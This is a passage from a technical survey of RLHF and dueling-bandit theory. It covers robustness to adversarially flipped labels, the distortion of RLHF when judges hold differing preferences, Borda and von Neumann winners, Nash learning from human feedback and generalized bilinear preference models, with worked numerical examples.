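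In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a general preference data set and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from the same benchmark, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The gains are substantial, but the test doesn't isolate their cause. AuxDPO's extra numbers also change how strongly each comparison affects training, so it might help even where the policy class is large enough.

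XPO's theorem assumes policy realizability, which rules out Gopalan and colleagues' example. Without that assumption, the bonus may not correct the error, because every policy it can select implies a wrong reward.

### Corrupted answers

Another way to model wrong answers is to let an adversary flip some of them. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) assumes linear rewards and an adversary who sees each pair and the judge's true answer before deciding whether to reverse it. The adversary can reverse at most C answers in T rounds.

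Their algorithm gives each duel a weight of

$$w = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\alpha}{\text{width of the pair}}\right\}$$

when it fits the rewards. A flipped answer does the most damage on an unfamiliar pair, where few other duels contradict it. The weights limit the effect of each flip on the confidence radius to about α, so C flips together add at most about αC. With α proportional to √d/C, this is no larger than the ordinary statistical error. The price is that the learner also gives less weight to honest answers about unfamiliar pairs.

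With κ defined as in the earlier sections, the regret is of order

$$\kappa\,d\left(\sqrt{T} + C\right),$$

up to logarithms. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for general link functions. For the logistic function they remove κ from the √T term, but a factor of κ remains next to C, because the adversary can save her flips for duels on the flat part of the curve.

If C is at most of order √T, the flips don't change the order of the bound. That allows about 1,000 flips in a million duels, or 0.1%. The algorithm also needs a limit on C in advance. If the number of flips exceeds that limit, the only guarantee is the trivial one that regret is at most proportional to T. Di and colleagues cite a proof that, against such a strong adversary, no algorithm can have nearly optimal regret without corruption and also keep its regret sublinear when the number of flips goes beyond the order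 of √T.

Human biases usually affect a constant share of judgments. Suppose a tenth of judges always pick the longer response, and this changes half of their choices. Then C is 5% of T. With ten features and R = 2, κ·d·C is about 4.8 per round, ignoring the hidden constant. Regret counted over both options can't exceed 4 per round, so the bound is uninformative. If R is 10 instead, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one judgment in 11,000 is flipped.

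Some loss is unavoidable because an adversary who flips 5% of all answers can turn a 55% win rate, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2, into 50%. No algorithm can then tell which option is better. But the bounds are pessimistic about errors that favour no option. A judge who answers at random 10% of the time also reverses 5% of the answers on average, but the better option in each pair still wins more than half the time.

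Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, extends the method to answers that arrive late. The algorithm also allows for features that become visible only after the choice, such as the temperature of a delivered meal. If the learner can predict these features accurately enough, regret is of order

$$d\left(\sqrt{T} + C + D\right),$$

with κ treated as a constant. D is the average delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. The corruption term is still proportional to C, so the bound is equally useless when a constant share of answers is biased. Oh also warns that such methods might filter out the legitimate answers of a minority as if they were noise.

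### Judges with different rewards

A model that fits every individual judge may not fit their pooled answers, as the earlier examples showed, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the same point. Reward regret can still be meaningful if we average the judges' own rewards. The question is then how far the pooled duels lead a learner from the option with the highest average reward.

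In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) answer this for unlimited data. They assume that each judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with her own rewards between 0 and R. A learning method's distortion is the highest average reward any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average reward of the policy the method returns, in the worst case over populations.

Their results depend on the ratio

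$$D(R) = \frac{1/4}{\big(\sigma(R)-\tfrac12\big)/R} = \frac{R}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-R}}{1-e^{-R}}.$$

This ratio is the steepest slope of the logistic function divided by its average slope between 0 and R. If the logistic function were a straight line, we could compute average rewards from average win probabilities, and the ratio would be 1.

If each judge answers only one duel, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(R) when there are many options. Suppose R = 5 and 4.8% of judges give one special option a reward of 5 and every other option 0. The remaining judges give the special option 0 and every other option 0.1. The minority almost always votes for the special option, and the majority votes against it slightly more than half the time. These votes balance, so every pair of options splits evenly.

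The special option has an average reward of 0.24, compared with 0.095 for the others, but this difference doesn't show up in the duel outcomes. A learner can only guess which option is special, and with many options it will almost certainly guess wrong. A judge who cares 50 times as much can't have 50 times the influence on the outcomes, because the probability that she picks her preferred option is already close to 1.

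Standard RLHF can do worse than this. If the learner draws the two options in each duel independently, the fitted rewards rank the options by their Borda scores, with each opponent weighted by how often it appears. Gölz and colleagues show that if the policy may move any distance from the reference policy, the distortion is at most D(R)² and, for large R, at least about R.

| Reward range R | Unavoidable distortion D(R) | Upper bound for RLHF, D(R)² |
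|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in R. The proof uses the same mechanism as the A/B/C matrix. For R = 5, suppose 97.5% of judges give three answers, D, E and F, rewards of 1, 0 and 5, and the other 2.5% give them 0, 5 and 0. D has a higher average reward than E (0.975 compared with 0.125) and beats it 71% of the time. But E beats F slightly more often than D does (3.14% of the time compared with 3.00%), so if nearly all the duels are against F, the fit puts E slightly above D.

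This wouldn't matter if the policy could choose F, which has the highest average reward. But suppose the reference policy produces D and E about equally often and almost never produces F. A KL limit can then prevent the policy from putting much probability on F while still letting it choose freely between D and E. RLHF puts almost all the probability on E, and the distortion is about 8. With R = 10, a similar example needs only two unusual judges in 10,000, and the distortion is about 500.

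The fitted lead of E over D in the first example is only 0.04. With an ordinary KL penalty of β = 0.1, the policy would favour E by a factor of only 1.6, so the full loss appears only at a much smaller β. The example also requires the learner to compare answers that the reference policy rarely writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can be exponential when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself. They show that if the two answers in a duel are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF may be unbounded, whatever R is. They consider this a concern for the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

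Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats, without fitting a reward model. It attains the best possible distortion D(R) with or without a KL limit.

Distortion, unlike regret, is a ratio, so it depends on the zero point of each judge's reward scale, which duels can't determine. Adding 10 to every reward would bring all the ratios in these examples close to 1 without changing any choice. Regret is based on differences in reward, which this shift would not change. A learner that settles on an ordinary option in the first example loses 0.15 per round, and one that settles on E loses 0.85 per round against D.

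### What simulated labels can test

Many experiments on regret draw the judge's answers from a Bradley–Terry model with known rewards. This lets the experimenter compute regret exactly, which is impossible when the rewards exist only in people's heads. Such experiments can also show that an algorithm works far better than its bound, or that an approximation in the code does little harm. They can't show that the algorithm will work with human judges, because the simulated answers satisfy the Bradley–Terry assumption by construction.

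Oh's main experiments use a Bradley–Terry judge, ten options and ten visible features, but an adversary flips 25 answers and many answers arrive late. Over ten runs, Oh's algorithm had lower average regret than the earlier method of Di and colleagues. This supports the weighting rule when errors are few and the learner knows in advance the maximum number of errors. It provides little evidence about how the rule handles a bias that affects a fixed share of answers.

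Language-model experiments that use a reward model as judge are similarly limited. The judge gives each answer a single score, which rules out preference cycles and disagreements between groups of judges. These experiments can still test what happens when realizability fails, if the judge's rewards are too complex for the learner's policy class. Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example shows that DPO can fail in this case even when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

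A more demanding simulation would draw answers from a preference matrix like the A/B/C one, or from several groups of judges, and measure preference regret. It should also vary the initial pairs, because an algorithm that finds A from a balanced start may still settle on B after starting with many duels against C.

With real judges, a researcher can hold back one pair, predict its win rate from the other pairs, and then run duels to test the prediction. In the A/B/C matrix, the duels against C imply that B beats A 93% of the time. If the true rate is 40%, five duels between A and B give, on average, odds of about 100 to one against the prediction.

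## Guarantees that assume no reward function

RUCB does not assume a reward function, but it does assume that a Condorcet winner exists. Other methods assume neither and aim for the Borda winner or the von Neumann winner, which exist for every preference matrix. Aiming for the Borda winner leads to higher regret than aiming for the von Neumann winner.

### Why Borda regret grows faster than √T

In the A/B/C matrix, B is the Borda winner only because it beats C 95% of the time. Duels between A and B don't measure this, and A wins 60% of them, so a learner that relied on them would wrongly choose A. The learner has to keep showing C, the worst option, and every duel between B and C adds 0.225 to Borda regret.

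This conflict can't arise under the Bradley–Terry model, where the Condorcet and Borda winners coincide. In *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, Wu and colleagues point out that Borda regret is then at most a constant times reward regret, so the earlier linear algorithms already keep it at order √T.

Without a reward function, no algorithm can guarantee √T Borda regret. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) proves this using K options, half good and half bad. Good options beat bad ones with probability 0.9, except for one good option that beats them with probability 0.9 + ε. Options in the same half are evenly matched, so Borda scores are about 0.7 for good options and 0.3 for bad ones.

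Only duels between good and bad options can show which option is special, and each adds about 0.2 to regret. Finding the special option takes on the order of K/ε² of them. A learner that settles for another good option instead loses about ε/2 in every round. Regret is therefore at least of order

$$\min\left\{\varepsilon T,\; \frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

The two terms are equal at ε = (K/T)^(1/3), which gives a regret lower bound of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner drops bad options early, so exploration adds less regret per round as learning proceeds. Here the learner must keep comparing other options against the bad ones, so exploration adds as much regret per round at the end as at the start.

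The rate also depends on counting both options in the regret. If regret counted only the first option in each duel, the learner could draw the second at random from the whole list. A win or loss would then be an unbiased measurement of the first option's Borda score, and any standard bandit algorithm would achieve √T regret. But the random opponents are on average much worse than the Borda winner, so regret that counts them grows in proportion to T.

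### Preferences that change

Saha and colleagues' algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. This holds even if the preference matrix changes every round, as long as the sequence of matrices is fixed in advance. Regret is measured against the option with the highest total Borda score over the run.

In each round, the algorithm draws both options independently from a distribution q_t. If option i wins as the first of the pair against b, its estimated score for that round is

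$$\frac{1}{K\,q_t(i)\,q_t(b)},$$

and all other estimates are zero. A win over an opponent that the learner rarely plays counts for more, which makes the estimate correct on average. With ten options, a win by an option with probability 0.5 over one with probability 0.01 counts as 20. The algorithm then raises the probability of each option exponentially in its total estimated score.

These estimates are very noisy when some opponents are rare, so the algorithm makes a fraction γ of its choices uniformly at random. A larger γ reduces the noise but adds regret of order γT. With ten options and a million rounds, the theorem sets γ to about 3% and bounds expected regret by about 171,000, or 0.17 per round.

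This result does not require the judge's preferences to stay fixed, but low regret is a weaker guarantee when they change. Suppose the first of two options wins 90% of duels in the first half of the run and 10% in the second half. Both options have the same total score, so a learner that always plays the first has zero regret against the best single option. Its average score is 0.5, while a learner that switched at the right time would have scored 0.9 throughout.

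Saha and colleagues obtain regret of order (K/Δ²)·log T by comparing random pairs until a winner is clear, provided one option's average score stays ahead of every other option's by at least Δ. An ordinary bandit algorithm would achieve (K/Δ)·log T. The bound has an extra factor of 1/Δ because each duel used to separate two nearly equal options adds a constant amount of regret, compared with about Δ in the ordinary problem.

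### Borda regret with features

To handle many options, Wu and colleagues assume that each pair of options has d known features and that a known link function turns a weighted sum of them into the win probability. Because the features describe pairs rather than single options, the model can represent cyclic preferences. They prove a lower bound on regret of order d^(2/3)·T^(2/3) and nearly match it with an algorithm that separates exploration from exploitation.

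The algorithm first compares pairs chosen to cover the feature space evenly, then fits the weights by maximum likelihood. It uses the fit to estimate every option's Borda score and plays the option with the highest estimate against itself for the remaining rounds. For K options, different settings give a bound of order (d log K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which is smaller unless K is exponentially large in d. Both upper bounds contain the curvature factor κ.

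Wu and colleagues fitted a model to crowdworkers' comparisons of 100 historical events, then tested the algorithm on answers simulated from that model. Over a million rounds, the algorithm had lower regret than Dueling-EXP3, which can't use features. The regret of a standard bandit algorithm with random opponents grew linearly, as expected from the argument above.

### Solving the game

We can find a von Neumann winner by checking a mixture against each option. In the rock-paper-scissors matrix, a mixture wins at least half its duels against rock only if it contains at least as much paper as scissors. It needs at least as much scissors as rock to do the same against paper, and at least as much rock as paper to do so against scissors. All three conditions hold only if the shares are equal.

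If rock beats scissors 95% of the time instead of two thirds, the winning mixture contains 57% paper and 21% each of rock and scissors. Making rock stronger unexpectedly shifts the mixture towards paper, the option that beats it.

A learner can find such a mixture by playing against itself. Suppose it draws both options from its current mixture π_t and counts a win by the first as a payoff of 1. Its expected payoff is always 1/2, because both options come from the same mixture. Bandit algorithms for changing payoffs keep the total within some amount ρ of what any fixed option c would have earned against the same opponents, so

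$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(c,\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac T2 + \rho,$$

where p(c, π_t) is the probability that c beats a draw from π_t. No option therefore beats the average of the learner's mixtures by a margin of more than ρ/T. For K options, a standard algorithm has an expected ρ of at most √(2KT ln K), which is about 6,800 for ten options after a million rounds.

The rate is √T because this regret counts wins against the opponents the learner plays, so every duel measures it directly. Borda regret instead weights all opponents equally, including those a good learner would stop playing.

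Dudík and colleagues (2015) proved a bound of this kind for policies that use context, with two copies of a learning algorithm playing each other. The bound holds even for adversarial data, but the algorithm's computing time grows in proportion to the number of policies. Swamy and colleagues (2024) showed that one learner playing itself is enough, because the game is symmetric. In their practical version, the current policy produces several answers, a judge compares them, and each answer's reward is its share of wins.

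### Nash learning for language models

The self-play guarantee covers the average of all mixtures, and the latest one may be poor. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that favours rock will shift towards paper, and then towards scissors. The policy can keep cycling this way while its average approaches the even mixture. Returning the average of many language models means storing them all and picking one at random for each prompt.

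Munos and colleagues (2024) address this in Nash learning from human feedback by adding a KL penalty for both players. They train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts which one wins, then look for the equilibrium of

$$J_\beta(\pi,\pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),$$

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an answer from π beats one from π′. In their algorithm, the current policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium, assuming the learner can evaluate the preference model exactly.

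The equilibrium policy π* has a form familiar from ordinary RLHF. As Wu and colleagues show in their work on greedy sampling, it satisfies

$$\pi^\star(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\; e^{P(y \succ \pi^\star)/\beta}.$$

Methods that assume no reward function use an answer's win rate against the policy itself in place of the reward. For the A/B/C matrix with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are 64% for A, 30% for B and 6% for C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of duels would instead rank B first.

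Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the exponent stays bounded however large the reward range is. The disadvantage is that an answer that wins 99.99% of its duels gets hardly more weight than one that wins 99%, even if the judge's underlying rewards for the two answers differ a lot.

### What regret means in a game

Recent theory measures a policy by its dual gap, which is how far the value J_β falls below one half against the opponent's best response. Regret is the sum of these gaps over all rounds. With no penalty, a policy that always plays rock in the original matrix has a gap of 1/6, because paper beats it two thirds of the time.

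This definition is stricter than regret against the best fixed opponent because the opponent can change every round. A learner that plays rock, paper and scissors in rotation has no regret against any fixed opponent, but its dual gap is 1/6 in every round.

The definition is more lenient in another respect. It usually covers only the first player's policy, on the grounds that developers deploy that one. The second player can then explore with poor answers without adding to the regret, as in XPO's guarantee.

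### The generalized bilinear preference model

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use a model in which each option a has a known vector of d features φ(a), and

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\varphi(a)^\top\,\Theta\,\varphi(b)\big).$$

The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two options reverses the sign of the score. It also has rank at most 2r, so when r is small, a few patterns explain all the preferences.

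With two features u and v, the score is s(u_a v_b − v_a u_b) for some number s. If every option has v = 1, this is s(u_a − u_b), which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward su. To get a cycle, we can place rock at (1, 0), scissors at (−0.5, 0.87) and paper at (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. With s = 0.8, each option beats the next with a score of 0.69, so it wins two thirds of their duels, as in the original matrix.

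Two suitably chosen features per option can represent any preference matrix over three options, including A/B/C. For a hundred options with unrestricted features, a rank-2 matrix Θ leaves 197 free parameters, compared with 99 for the Bradley–Terry model and 4,950 for a separate parameter for each pair.

Lee and colleagues prove that the dual gap is at most proportional to the square of the error in Θ. If both players used the same policy, skew-symmetry would cancel the error's first-order effect. An error therefore matters to first order only if the best response differs from the learner's policy. But the penalty makes large differences expensive for the opponent, so a small gap implies that the two policies are close. If e is the error and X the gap, this gives, up to constants,

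$$X \;\le\; e\sqrt{X/\beta} + e^2,$$

which means that X is at most of order e²/β for small β. The argument works for any strongly convex penalty, a class that includes KL and several alternatives.

The bounds also require feature diversity, which means the learner must have an exploration policy whose answers cover every direction in feature space. The constant C measures how well the answers cover the direction they cover least. For the three options above, choosing each equally often gives C = 0.5, the best possible value with two features. Choosing rock 98% of the time and the others 1% each lowers C to 0.015.

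With greedy sampling for the first player and the exploration policy for the second, the regret is of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{\kappa\,d^4}{\beta\,C}(\log T)^2,\;\; d^2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,T}{C}}\,\log T\right\}.$$

Neither term is exponential in 1/β, whereas the earlier greedy-sampling bound has a factor of e^(9/β) when Lee and colleagues apply it to their model. However, the earlier bound does not require feature diversity.

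The polynomial factors are still large. With d = 10 features, κ = 9.5, β = 0.1 and C at its maximum of 1/d = 0.1, the bound falls below a loss of 1/2 per round only after more than a billion duels, even ignoring constants. The logarithmic term becomes the smaller one after about 50 billion duels. An eight-billion-parameter language model may represent an answer with d = 4,096 numbers, which would make the factor d⁴/C at least 10¹⁸.

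A second algorithm explores for a number of rounds proportional to √T, fits a low-rank Θ, and then uses the resulting equilibrium policy for both players. For a fixed penalty, its regret is of order (κ/C²)·√(rT/β), up to logarithmic factors. The dimension d no longer appears explicitly, but 1/C² is at least d². An advantage over greedy sampling is that judges see no exploratory answers after the first phase.

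The bilinear structure doesn't lower the growth rate of Borda regret. In *GL-LowPopArt*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound of order T^(2/3) on Borda regret for this model and say they believe the rate is unavoidable. It is unavoidable at least when each option has its own feature, because the matrix with a good half and a bad half then fits the model with rank 2, so the earlier lower bound applies.

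### How general the guarantees are

Most methods for general preferences don't assume a reward function but still assume realizability. The greedy-sampling theorems of Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues assume that the true preference function belongs to a known finite class. The bilinear model assumes known features and a known link function. A wrong class can lead to wrong conclusions, just as the Bradley–Terry model can. Methods for short lists avoid the assumption by treating every pair separately, but a language model could write too many answers for this to be possible.

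Most of these theorems also assume that preferences stay fixed. With many judges, the preference function is the pooled win rate, which carries little information about how strongly each judge prefers one option. Suppose 60% of judges give A a reward 3 higher than B, and the other 40% give B a reward 9 higher than A. A wins 57% of the duels and is the von Neumann winner, although B's average reward is 1.8 higher. A Bradley–Terry fit would also put A first, so neither approach recovers the information about preference strength that is lost in pooling.

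Winning half of all duels is also a weak standard, since every policy does so against itself. If all the available answers are wrong, an equilibrium among them has zero regret. In the earlier cycle where each group of judges gives its three choices rewards of 6, 3 and 0, every option has an average reward of 3. The equilibrium mixture therefore gives judges no more reward on average than always playing rock, and its advantage is that no other option beats it.

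### Reward models or general preferences

Lee and colleagues justify the general approach by pointing to cycles and diversity in human preferences, although the evidence on how often people's preferences form cycles is mixed. The A/B/C matrix suggests another reason, which doesn't depend on cycles. A Bradley–Terry learner that has compared A and B only with C becomes wrongly confident that B beats A. Under a bilinear model with unrestricted features, those comparisons don't determine whether B beats A, so a learner that tracks its uncertainty has a reason to compare the two directly.

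If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that test is mostly wasted effort. A reward model also scores each answer separately, so developers can rank a thousand answers with a thousand evaluations, while a preference model would need 499,500 to compare every pair. The reward model also yields a single best answer, whereas an equilibrium may require randomizing among several.

When a Condorcet winner exists and strong transitivity holds, the two approaches identify the same best option, and the general approach mainly adds overhead. The general approach is most useful when similar answers are easier to compare than different ones, or when groups of judges disagree.
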